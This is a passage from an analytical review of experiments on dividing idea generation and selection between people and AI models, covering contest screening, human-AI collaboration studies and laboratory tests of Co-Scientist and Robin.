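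Gemini did detect this when the researchers asked about it directly. On a scale from 0 to 3 of how closely a question was tied to its source, it rated the studies' own questions 0.47 on average and each model's best questions between 1.00 and 1.55. A machine judge seems to be more useful when asked about a specific known weakness than when asked about novelty in general.

### Screening in innovation contests

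Companies had the same problem before language models, when they invited the public to submit product ideas and received thousands. Bell, Pescher, Tellis and Füller (2024), in *Can AI Help in Ideation?*, studied 21 such contests with 4,191 ideas. They screened the ideas with a simple regression that kept only the most useful predictors. Neither this model nor any published alternative could reliably identify the ideas that experts thought best, but the model was good at identifying the ones they thought bad.

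The best version removed 44% of the ideas and lost 14% of the good ones, whereas removing 44% at random would have lost 44% of the good ones. If the scores follow a bell curve and good ideas are rare, the model ranks a good idea above an ordinary one about three times in four. At the Stanford reviewers' pace, reading a pool of 200 ideas takes 106 hours, and a cut of that size would save about 47 of them.

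A more cautious two-step version removed 21% of the ideas without losing any contest's first-place winner. Assuming one winner per contest, removing the same share at random would have kept every winner less than 1% of the time. With only 21 winners, though, the true rate of losing a winner could be as high as 13%.

One of the most useful predictors was how unusual an idea's words were compared with those of other ideas. Experts tended to reject ideas with unusual wording. Bell and colleagues argue that ideas with more typical words are more inclusive and richer, so they appeal to more people. Unusual words can also mean that the contestant misread the brief or wrote about something else. Experts may also have found conventional ideas easier to understand and mistaken this for quality.

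The data can't settle this, because the measure of a good idea was the experts' own approval and nobody followed the rejected products to market. But the 14% of good ideas that a screen like this loses are unlikely to be a random sample. They will mostly be ideas described in unusual words, which may include the most original.

In an AI pool, wording is a weaker sign of effort and understanding, so unusual wording is more likely to mean the idea itself is unusual. A laboratory that copied the contest model could discard the few ideas that differ from the hundreds of near-repeats.

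### People who see the machine's recommendation

A machine can also advise the person who decides, without removing any ideas. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for solutions to social problems. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 volunteers made 3,002 screening decisions about 48 entries to a global health contest.

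The researchers randomly divided the screeners into three groups. One worked without AI help, one saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and one saw the recommendation with a written explanation. Some screening criteria were factual and others required judgement.

Screeners who saw the AI's recommendations made decisions that matched them 19 percentage points more often than screeners who worked alone. The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. On criteria that called for judgement, screeners followed the AI even more often when it explained its recommendations, by 12 percentage points according to an earlier version of the paper. Explanations made no significant difference on factual criteria.

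Lane and colleagues compared the decisions with in-depth expert evaluations and found that both groups with AI help had done better than the group without it. The explanations increased screeners' trust in the recommendations but did not improve their decisions, and may have led them to reject more entries with high potential.

People usually hope instead that an explanation will help a reader spot a bad argument and overrule it. That takes time and attention, and screeners working quickly through many entries have little of either. A plausible explanation is also poor evidence that the verdict is sound. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) describes a test on 1,381 research ideas in which language models gave reasons much like those of human experts, but their novelty scores differed considerably from the experts' scores.

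The experiment covered only 48 entries, all from people, and again used expert opinion to measure quality. Later models may give better advice, but they also write more persuasively. A laboratory could reduce the risk that bad advice sways readers by having each reader record a verdict before seeing the machine's, though this saves no reading time.

### How deep to cut

Whether a machine screen helps depends mostly on how many ideas it removes. The table gives the chance that the best of 200 ideas survives screening by a model whose scores correlate with quality at r = 0.35, assuming quality follows a bell curve. This correlation is generous, since 0.35 was the best that any prompted judge achieved against scientists' ratings, and the correlation with results is probably lower. In the last column, the best idea is also unusual, and the model marks it down by one standard deviation of its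 scores.

| The screen | Best idea survives | Best idea survives if marked down as unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 44% of the pool | 88% | 55% |
| Keeps only the top 10% | 37% | 8% |

A machine that judges ideas poorly does little harm if it removes only a small share of the pool, but a machine that keeps only the top twenty will usually discard the best idea, and almost always will if that idea is unusual.

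A light cut can help more by freeing reading time than by removing weak ideas. One reader with r = 0.3 who scores all 200 ideas can expect to pick a winner 0.82 standard deviations above average. If the laboratory instead deletes half the pool at random and has two people read the rest, the total reading time is the same and the expected quality rises to 1.02, assuming the two readers' errors are independent. If half of their error variance is shared, it rises only to 0.86. Replacing the random deletion with a poor machine screen (r = 0.15) adds about another 0.1 in either case.

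That last gain depends on the machine making different mistakes from the readers. A reward model trained on the readers' own ratings saves time, because it mostly removes ideas they would have rejected anyway. But it will also remove the good ideas they tend to overlook, without their knowing. A model trained on experimental results complements a person better, because it may keep an idea the person would have dismissed. Factual checks, such as whether the dataset exists or whether the laboratory can afford the computing, carry less risk still, since they don't depend on anyone's taste.

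A group looking for unusual ideas should not let a machine rank them by overall quality, because expert approval and citations both favour work close to what the field already does. It can use a machine to remove duplicates and infeasible proposals, then shuffle the rest so that readers don't simply follow the machine's order.

The laboratory can also have someone read and rate a random sample of the rejected ideas without knowing that the machine rejected them. Reading twenty ideas takes about 11 hours. If the screen removed 88 ideas, a sample of twenty would have only a 23% chance of including any particular good one, so it would rescue few of them. But if readers rate the rejected ideas about as highly as the ones that passed, the screen isn't removing the ideas that readers consider worse.

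## Who generates and who selects: experiments on dividing the work

Besides using a model to screen ideas, a laboratory can divide the work of producing them between its researchers and a model. For example, the researchers could write ideas and have the model criticise them, instead of choosing among ideas the model wrote. Experimenters have often compared such arrangements for products, stories and advertisements, but hardly ever for research ideas.

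### The possible designs

The table lists five ways to divide the work. The last column estimates how many ideas people could consider under each one with 106 hours of human work in total. The estimates use the times from the 2024 Stanford study (5.5 hours to write an idea and 32 minutes to judge one) and assume that revising an idea after criticism takes another hour.

| Who generates | Who selects | What people spend time on | Ideas considered in 106 hours |
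|---|---|---|---|
| AI | People | Reading | 200 |
| AI | AI | Almost nothing | Thousands |
| People | People | Writing and reading | 17 |
| People | AI | Writing | 19 |
| People, who revise after AI criticism | People | Writing, revising and reading | 15 |

The selection formula gives a rough estimate of how much the larger pool helps. With r = 0.3, a person picking from 200 AI ideas can expect to choose one 0.82 standard deviations above the pool's average, compared with 0.52 when picking from 15 revised human ideas. If both pools vary equally in quality, the expected pick from the AI pool is better unless the revised ideas are at least 0.3 standard deviations better on average. With r = 0.6, they would have to be 0.61 better. The worse people are at choosing, the more they therefore gain from criticism that improves every idea, relative to a larger pool.

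### What a fair comparison holds equal

An experimenter can't give people and a model both equal time and the same number of ideas, because the model writes 200 ideas in the time a person takes to write one or two. Equal time is more useful to a laboratory planning its next month, while equal numbers of ideas are better for finding out which side has better ideas. *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (2026) gave people the same amount of time to think of unusual uses for objects with either a human partner or GPT-4, and their originality was statistically equivalent in the two conditions.

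The final judge also has to be the same for every design, must not know where an idea came from, and should not be a model that helped to write or choose it. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) shows why. Some people made advertisements with a GPT-4o partner and others with another person. AI raters gave higher marks to the text of the human-AI teams' advertisements and predicted more clicks for them. But when the researchers ran the advertisements on X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks, there was no overall difference between the two kinds of team.

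### Average quality and the top tenth

Some of the clearest evidence that models generate good ideas comes from a course at a US university. In 2021, before language models were in wide use, 50 MBA students proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 of these ideas, drawn at random, with 200 written by GPT-4. For half of the GPT-4 ideas, the researchers first gave GPT-4 six successful ideas from earlier classes. About 20 college-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from 0% to 100%.

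The students' ideas averaged 40.4%, while GPT-4's averaged 46.4% without the examples and 49.3% with them. Of the 40 highest-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4 and five from students, so a GPT-4 idea was seven times as likely as a student idea to reach the top tenth.

GPT-4's higher average rating is enough to explain that ratio, even if it has no special strength at producing outstanding ideas. The two groups' ratings varied about equally. If they follow bell curves of the same width, an average lead of about one standard deviation would put 2.5% of the students' ideas and 17.5% of GPT-4's in the top tenth, which matches the observed shares. However, Terwiesch and colleagues report that the lead was widest among the highest-rated ideas.

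The experiment tested only idea generation, since nobody had to choose among the ideas. Finding the top 40 took about 20 consumers per idea, and a single person would have been much less reliable.

Better writing doesn't explain GPT-4's lead. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style and showed both versions to a new panel, with no one seeing two versions of the same idea. Rewriting raised purchase intent by 0.9 percentage points, which was not significant, and the results rule out a gain of more than about 2.3 points. The result might differ for weaker writers, since the researchers note that MBA students get a lot of practice at pitching.

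Other experiments disagree about whether models have better ideas than people. Dolan (2025) reports in *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn’t outshined humans in creative idea generation* that Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer combined 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025. On average, blind judges rated AI ideas slightly more creative than human ones, but the difference was not significant, and most of it came from a few studies with very large effects. The experiments covered models up to GPT-4 and Claude, and the human participants ranged from professional designers to online workers. A laboratory can't assume from this result that a model's ideas will be better or worse on average than its own researchers' ideas.

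The evidence on novelty is no clearer. Consumers rated GPT-4's products slightly less novel than the students' (about 36% to 37%, against 41%). Terwiesch and colleagues also cite a study by Léonard Boussioux and colleagues of a contest for business ideas about reusing materials. Judges rated solutions that people had produced by guiding an AI model as more strategically viable than human solutions, but less novel. In the Stanford study, by contrast, reviewers rated Claude's research ideas as more novel than the human ones. This difference may arise because consumers recognise an existing product more easily than reviewers recognise an existing method under a new name.

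### Pools that repeat themselves

People who use the same model tend to arrive at the same ideas. Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch analysed five experiments, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. In one, people invented toys using a brick and a fan. 94% of ChatGPT users' ideas shared concepts with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people who didn't use ChatGPT were all different. Across all five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced the diversity of ideas in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons.

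Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found the same pattern in fiction. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some had no help, some could request one three-sentence starting idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than unaided stories. But the stories written with AI ideas resembled each other more, by about a tenth of the range among the unaided stories.

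Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using the model but readers get a narrower set of stories. Research has the same problem when many laboratories ask the same model similar questions. Each laboratory may get a better idea than it would have had alone, but the field tests fewer distinct ideas.

Within one laboratory, the effect depends on how diversity changes the quality of ideas. GPT-4's product ideas were closer to each other in meaning than the students' were, but their ratings varied about as much. The spread s in the selection formula was therefore about the same, and the loss came from the pool's smaller effective size. A laboratory can make up for that by generating more ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues found that when they increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the ideas covered almost as wide a range as people's did, though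 the model still had trouble producing some kinds of idea that people had thought of.

They also tested cheaper ways to make the model's ideas more diverse. Newer models gave more diverse ideas than older ones, though still less diverse than people's. Mixing ideas from different companies' models helped, as did giving the model a different persona or design constraint each time. Having people identify unmet needs and the model propose solutions worked particularly well. The equivalent in a laboratory would be for researchers to write the questions and the model to suggest methods or explanations. Bao and colleagues' survey divided the work in roughly this way, since each AI hypothesis answered a puzzle a scientist had already posed.

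### Who leads and who goes first

Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, compared three ways of sharing a writing task. On the first day, 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story without AI. On the second, they wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5, after the researchers had randomly assigned each student to one of three roles:

- Under "Human Confirmation", the model did everything from the idea to the editing, and the student only approved or rejected its work.
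- Under "Human Creativity", the student came up with the idea and outline, and the model wrote the story.
- Under "Copilot", the student and the model worked together throughout.

Four people rated each story from 1 to 7. From one day to the next, the overall quality of Human Confirmation stories fell by 0.43 points relative to Copilot stories, about a third of the standard deviation of a single rating. It also fell by 0.27 points relative to Human Creativity stories, but that difference was not quite significant. Human Creativity and Copilot did about equally well. All three took similar amounts of time, so limiting the student to approval did not save time.

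The stories were also most alike under Human Confirmation. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for Copilot, 0.71 for Human Creativity and 0.65 for the stories written without AI. Students who had written well on the first day did worse under Human Confirmation than under the other two designs.

Human Confirmation is a restrictive version of "AI generates, people select", because the students could only accept or reject what the model offered. A laboratory with 200 proposals can compare them with each other, so the result is better evidence about giving people only a veto than about having them choose from a large pool. ChatGPT 3.5 is also far weaker than current models, whose stories may leave less for a person to improve.

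Zenan Chen and Jason Chan (2024) made a similar comparison with advertising text, which they judged by clicks on social media. Experts and non-experts used a language model either as a "ghostwriter", which wrote the text, or as a "sounding board", which gave feedback on text the person wrote. The sounding board improved the non-experts' advertisements. The ghostwriter did not significantly help the non-experts and made the experts' advertisements worse, apparently because people stayed too close to the model's draft. The experiment is one of the few to compare AI generation directly with AI critique using a measured result instead of ratings, but it covers only a task that takes minutes and has a result within days.

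The order of work matters for a similar reason. In *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 people developed ideas for a piece of writing. Half used a language model from the start, and half used it only after thinking on their own. Those who started with the model had ideas much more similar to the model's (by 0.75 standard deviations). They also had fewer supporting ideas, 3.9 on average against 5.6, though a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

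*AI-Augmented Brainwriting* (Shaer, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses this order with groups. Everyone writes ideas silently before the group asks a model for more. The researchers tried the method with 16 students, too few to show whether it produced better ideas than the reverse order.

For a laboratory that wants both human and AI ideas in its pool, the easiest precaution is for the researchers to write theirs down before anyone opens the model's list. This keeps their ideas from becoming copies of the model's and doesn't lower the quality of the AI ideas.

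### Questions, suggestions and rewrites

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested several ways for a model to work on an idea that a person has already had. They asked 486 people in the UK for new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. Everyone who worked with GPT-4.1 in one of three structured ways wrote a first idea alone:

- In question mode, the model gave relevant facts and an analogy from another field, the person chose among three alternative ideas, and the model then asked questions to help develop the chosen one.
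- In suggestion mode, the model offered ready-made alternatives and improvements.
- In the rewriting mode, the model rewrote the idea in one go and the person could edit the result.

A fourth group chatted freely with GPT-4.1, and a control group had no AI. Four employees from a car maker's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. In a second experiment, 640 people proposed student products priced under £40, and 320 students rated them. The table gives the gain in rated quality over the control group, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a significant gain.

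| What the model did | Car features | Student products |
|---|---|---|
| Asked questions | 0.36* | 0.49* |
| Made suggestions | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Rewrote the idea | 0.55* | 0.50* |
| Chatted freely | 0.02 | −0.08 |

Rewriting and questioning both raised the ratings. Most people accepted the rewrite unchanged (90% in a sample of the conversations). The rewritten ideas were more alike than those from question mode in both experiments, and people felt less ownership of them. In the car experiment, question mode made people's ideas more varied than the ones they started with, while rewriting made them less varied. Question mode also took more mental effort.

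The students also rated how likely they would be to buy the products. The rewritten ideas averaged 2.24, slightly below the control group's 2.34, while the ideas from question mode averaged 2.51. Maier and colleagues write that the quality gains of both modes carried over to purchase intent, but their averages show the opposite for rewriting. Rewriting may have made the ideas sound more original and useful without making the students more likely to buy the products. This fits Terwiesch and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's wording left purchase intent almost unchanged.

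A gain of 0.36 to 0.49 from questioning is large compared with the 0.3 advantage that human ideas need to match a pool of 200 AI ideas when r = 0.3. The gain is probably somewhat larger relative to the real differences between ideas, because the raters' disagreements widened the spread of the ratings. If researchers gained as much from a model's questions, and if their unaided ideas were as good as the model's, a laboratory that chooses badly would do better to have people write the ideas and AI criticise them. A laboratory with r = 0.6 would still do better with the AI pool.

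Neither condition is safe to assume. The participants were members of the public who wrote a sentence or two about a subject they didn't work on, so they had a lot of room to improve. The gains are in ratings, and question mode was partly a selection task because people chose among three alternatives.

### AI feedback on research

Several studies have given researchers feedback from models, but most measured something other than whether the research improved. The largest, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), randomly chose which preprint authors across 150 fields would receive comments a system wrote specifically about their papers. Recipients were more likely to revise their papers soon afterwards. The effect was clearest among authors with shorter careers or fewer citations, and those working where English is not the main language.

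A revision isn't necessarily an improvement. Among authors who had hardly used language models before, those who received the feedback used them more in their writing during the following year, so some of the revisions may have been changes of wording. Less experienced authors may have had more to fix, or been less confident ignoring a bad comment.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) did measure quality, but with language models as the judges. In this simulation, models reviewed papers, and rejected papers were revised in line with the reviews and resubmitted. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 machine-written papers. The same kind of judge wrote the advice and graded the result, so the gain may show only that the revisions followed the advice. The papers were also selected for low scores, so regression to the mean could account for some of the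 gain. Every machine-written paper was accepted by the third round, but 5% of the human-written papers were still being rejected after six, which suggests that the judges favoured machine-written text.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised study at ICLR 2025 in which a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave reviewers feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, half of the conference's total, to make them clearer and more useful. Better reviews could help people select papers, but the study didn't test whether the papers got better.

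*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) comes closest to the question a laboratory faces. Researchers developed proposals either with AI or with another person, then submitted a revised version. Human experts scored the human-AI proposals higher for correctness and soundness. But the two kinds of proposal addressed the same research question in only one of the 20 cases, so the human-AI proposals may have scored higher partly because their questions were easier.

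To isolate the effect of revising, the researchers also subtracted the human pairs' gain between versions from the human-AI pairs' gain. This removes any advantage a question gives to both versions, but it doesn't account for some questions leaving more room for improvement than others. The study compares an AI partner with a human partner throughout, so it doesn't show whether AI helps more as a source of ideas or as a critic.

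The evidence that AI critique improves research ideas is therefore limited. AI feedback leads some authors to revise, and experts may find proposals developed with AI sounder, but none of these studies followed a criticised idea through to its results.

### Deciding and creating

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.23). The losses came from tasks in which people chose among a fixed set of options, where the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. In tasks that involved creating something, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain could be chance, as it rests on only 34 results,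 but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Choosing from a pool is a decision task, while writing or revising an idea is a creation task. The analysis would therefore predict that AI helps when people write or revise ideas with it, but that a person who chooses with AI advice will do worse than the better of the two would alone. It predicts less about a person who picks alone from an AI-generated pool, because the person and the AI then do separate tasks. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work this way, and their average gain of 0.22 was not significant.

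The experiments on ideas fit the prediction only partly. Question mode and rewriting both raised the ratings of people's ideas, but suggestions and free chat did not, although all four are creative tasks. Most of these experiments also had no group in which AI worked alone, so they can't show that the combination beat both people alone and AI alone. Terwiesch and colleagues' rewriting test comes closest to that comparison. Student ideas reworded by GPT-4 gained at most a couple of points and still scored well below the 46% to 49% that GPT-4's own ideas scored with a different panel, so the combination did worse than AI alone on this creative task.

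In the 2024 analysis, whether people or AI did better alone explains this better than the kind of task does. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than AI, but fell short of AI by 0.54 when AI was better. In one set of experiments, people alone identified fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

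Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. A simpler explanation may be that people gave their own views more weight, since they made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Suppose a person and a machine both score ideas, with independent errors, and the person's score counts twice as much as the machine's. The table compares the resulting r with the r from equal weights.

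| | Person alone | Machine alone | Person counts double | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person is the better judge | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Machine is the better judge | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

A person who always gives their own view more weight than the machine's will do better than either judge alone when they are the better judge, and worse than the machine alone when they aren't. This takes no skill at deciding when to trust the machine. The best weights would give an r of 0.55 in either row, so the combination can beat both judges, but only if the better one gets more weight.

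In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis that covers generative AI, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 release has 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

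In the newer data, AI alone beat people alone in decision tasks, but they did about equally well in creative ones. This supports the idea that what matters is who is better at the task. Combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, which favours splitting generation and selection between them. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

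It isn't clear whether people or models judge research ideas better. The trained GPT-4.1 beat the experts on Wen and colleagues' pairs of methods, but Chenglei Si's picks from the Stanford pool scored somewhat higher than Claude's. A laboratory would need to test both its members and its model on ideas with known results before deciding how much weight to give each.

### From products and stories to research

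The results on generating ideas carry over least well from consumer products to research, because the two fields measure quality differently. In a consumer product test, potential buyers rate the ideas, and earlier work that Terwiesch and colleagues cite found their average purchase intent to be the best available predictor of a product's value. Reviewers' scores for research proposals are only forecasts, and in the Stanford work the AI ideas' lead as proposals disappeared once people carried them out. GPT-4's lead in products is therefore no reason to expect better research results from a model's ideas.

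In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, AI ideas helped less creative writers the most, raising their scores by 10.7% for novelty and 11.5% for usefulness, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, stronger writers did best when they led the early work, and in Chen and Chan's, experts did worse with an AI ghostwriter. Researchers working in their own field are more like the strong writers, so they may gain less from AI help and lose more by handing idea generation to AI.

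That pattern could change as models improve, since all these experiments used GPT-4.1 or older models. Weaker participants gained the most because the model was better than they were, and a model better than the experts could help experts in the same way. People's tendency to copy what they see first seems less likely to change, because a better model would give them more reason to copy it.

The loss of diversity probably carries over to research. It appeared in ideas for toys, products and stories, and most of the research ideas in the Stanford pools were near-copies of each other. It may even be more serious in research, because an idea that many groups have already had is worth little to any of them, while several shops can sell the same product.

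None of these experiments had people search a large pool. Doshi and Hauser's writers could see at most five AI ideas, and Maier and colleagues' participants chose among three. The main advantage of letting AI generate ideas is the size of the pool, so experiments with so few ideas barely test it.

### The missing trial

No published experiment seems to have independently varied who generates research ideas and who selects among them. The 2024 Stanford study came closest, but nobody chose among its human ideas, and it did not include AI critique.

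A trial of how best to divide the work would vary both who generates the ideas and who selects them. The ideas would come from AI, researchers, or researchers who revised their ideas after AI criticism. For each source, a person, a model or a random draw would pick the idea. Comparison with the random draw would show whether the person or model chose better than chance.

Every group that used people would get the same total amount of their time, say 20 hours. That is enough to judge about 37 AI ideas, or to write and compare three human ones. All the ideas would answer the same questions, and a model would rewrite them in one format while someone checked that their content hadn't changed. Other researchers, who didn't know where an idea came from, would then carry out the chosen ideas, and separate reviewers would score the results.

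With nine combinations and 21 finished projects in each, the trial would have 189 projects. Each source of ideas and each way of selecting would have 63, enough to detect a difference of half a point in the final scores. At the $2,900 per project that Si and colleagues paid in their execution study, the trial would cost about $550,000. If people dropped out as often as they did in that study, about 290 would have to start.

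Even this would be too small to compare two particular combinations reliably. For example, comparing AI ideas that a person picked with human ideas that AI had criticised needs 63 projects on each side. A laboratory that cares only about those two combinations would do better to test just them, though without a random draw it wouldn't learn why one did better.

Heshmati and Li (2025) registered a trial, *The Effect of AI on Idea Generation and Evaluation*, to test whether generating ideas with AI changes how well people judge ideas afterwards. Half of the 200 planned participants would generate business ideas with ChatGPT and half without it. Everyone would then generate and judge ideas without AI, and the researchers would compare the judgements with how the businesses had performed. The registry listed the trial as completed in July 2026 but had no results.

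## Choosing among AI hypotheses in working laboratories

Several laboratories have already tested AI-generated hypotheses at the bench without waiting for such a trial. Their accounts describe who narrowed each pool and what happened to the ideas they chose. Most of these accounts come from the organisations that built the systems, and successes are more likely to be published than failures.

### 108 strategies against one protein

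In July 2026 Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, asked Google's Co-Scientist how to attack MYC. This protein is overactive in most cancers, and researchers have struggled for decades to block it. Overnight, the system read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one, according to a *Nature* feature by Elie Dolgin of 24 September, which the news site Infobae summarised.

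The remaining strategy was to glue together the clusters of proteins that switch on the gene until the cell could no longer read the DNA. Dewpoint Therapeutics, a company that Pertl's supervisor co-founded, is pursuing the opposite approach, which is to dissolve the clusters. Pertl's colleague Kalon Overholt said they had never thought of anything like the gluing strategy. His remark is good evidence that the idea was new to the laboratory, but it doesn't show whether the idea works.

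Pertl and Overholt influenced the outcome most before the system generated any strategies. They spent almost an hour correcting its interpretation of the question, because it had treated the protein clusters as the drug instead of the target and had assumed that the clusters always activate genes, when some repress them. Without those corrections, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong question, and choosing carefully among them would not have helped.

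Co-Scientist then narrowed the 108 strategies to one by itself. If its scores correlated at 0.35 with the strategies' real quality, which is a high estimate for a prompted judge, its choice would be the best of the 108 only about 6% of the time. A shortlist of its ten top-scoring strategies would include the best one about a third of the time, and Pertl could have read it in five or six hours at the Stanford reviewers' pace.

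Some weeks later, Pertl repeated the request with the time and budget of a doctorate as limits, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. Infobae concludes that the surprising idea appeared only because the first request set no limits on time or budget. That may be right, but Pertl ran each version only once, and these systems can give different answers to the same request. If the limits did make the difference, they removed every idea, including one that a richer laboratory might want. A group could avoid this by generating ideas without limits and then estimating the cost of the first experiment for each idea on the shortlist.

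### Five leukaemia drugs

In the best-known test of Co-Scientist, people made the final choice. The results appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, the same day as a paper about Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. According to the journal's press release on Nature Asia, both teams stressed that a scientist would always be involved.

The researchers asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They picked five from its list for laboratory tests, and three were active in cells, according to Geekweek's *Cyfrowi chemicy z intuicją*. With only five drugs tested, the true success rate of such picks could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

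Even a firm figure of 60% would be hard to interpret, because many drugs harm cultured cancer cells at a high enough dose, and a specialist choosing without the system might have done as well. Testing some of the drugs the researchers passed over would show whether their selection improved on the system's list, and testing a few that specialists had picked without the list would show whether the system helped.

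A drug can also work better in one test than in another. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) gives the example of KIRA6, another compound that Co-Scientist proposed. The researchers tested their candidates on four leukaemia cell lines, which represent different subtypes of the disease, and on a line of non-cancerous cells for comparison. KIRA6 was most active against one leukaemia line, and at least two of the others were less sensitive to it, so whether it counts as a hit depends on which line the researchers care about.

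*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses this study as an example of matching a claim to its evidence. The evidence supports the claim that, under expert guidance, Co-Scientist generated candidates and some of those selected for testing showed anti-tumour activity in specific cell lines. It is too strong to say that the system discovered new leukaemia treatments. The measure of success here is an experimental result, but an early one, because most of what decides whether a drug helps patients comes later.

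In a separate study of liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, researchers tested 25 drugs on small laboratory-grown models of the human liver. Co-Scientist had recommended three of the drugs, all of which alter how cells regulate their genes, and Thakur reports that two of the three significantly reduced scarring. This design comes closer to a test of selection because the recommended drugs went through the same experiment as many others. With only three recommendations, though, one different result would have changed the success rate by 33 percentage points.

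### Robin's thirty candidates

FutureHouse described Robin in more detail in a preprint a year before the *Nature* paper. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The choice took several steps:

1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. A language model ranked them, and Robin settled on helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis.
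2. Robin reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs or compounds that might do this.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared 300 randomly chosen pairs out of the 435 possible ones. It judged each candidate's scientific rationale, its pharmacology and the quality of the supporting studies, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into a ranking.
4. The researchers tested the top five. One of them, Y-27632, blocks an enzyme called ROCK, and the team took it into follow-up experiments.
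5. Robin proposed more drugs in the light of those results. The researchers tested ten, and another ROCK blocker, ripasudil, did best.

If the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the drugs' true effects, its top five would include the best of the 30 drugs about 40% of the time, compared with 17% for five drawn at random.

The AI judge that produced this ranking followed instructions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote using experts' choices between pairs of Robin's candidates. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, against about 3.3 expected by chance in a pool of 30. This overlap shows how well the judge reproduced the experts' preferences, but it would be inflated if some of the choices used to write the instructions were also used to check the result.

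When shown the same pair twice, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts 61% of the time. Two conference reviewers also agree on a pair of papers about 61% of the time, so by the same calculation, one reading by an expert has a correlation of only about 0.58 with that expert's settled opinion. A laboratory could therefore improve its choices a little by asking people to judge the same shortlist again on another day. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate, since one that always preferred the longer report would be perfectly consistent.

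Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human scientist's analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. A group deciding whether to spend a year on the drug would treat these results very differently. Ghareeb and colleagues describe only one extra step in the human analysis, subtracting background signal, but it made little difference, so it can't explain the gap.

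Ripasudil's lead over Y-27632 is also uncertain because the researchers tested each drug at the highest concentration they found in the literature, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 for Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure. Picking the best of ten noisy results also risks overestimating the winner (the optimizer's curse). Later experiments partly guard against this. FutureHouse (2025) reports that it validated its findings in cells taken from human retinas and identified a further candidate, KL001, that works through the cells' daily rhythm. These follow-ups come from Robin's developers, so they don't replace a test by an outside laboratory.

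It is unclear how many drugs failed, so a hit rate can't be calculated reliably. The two rounds of testing account for at most 16 compounds, since one of the five first-round candidates was a pair, but the preprint's methods section lists concentrations for 21.

Robin's first success was fairly close to existing knowledge. When Ghareeb and colleagues examined why Robin had proposed Y-27632, they found that its literature search included a paper showing that the compound improved phagocytosis in these same cells. They claim novelty because nobody had proposed ROCK blockers for the dry form of the disease on these grounds. Connecting a neglected result to a disease is useful, and it may be where reading hundreds of papers helps most. The earlier result also made this choice easier than one between untested mechanisms.

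### Papers that people picked before submission

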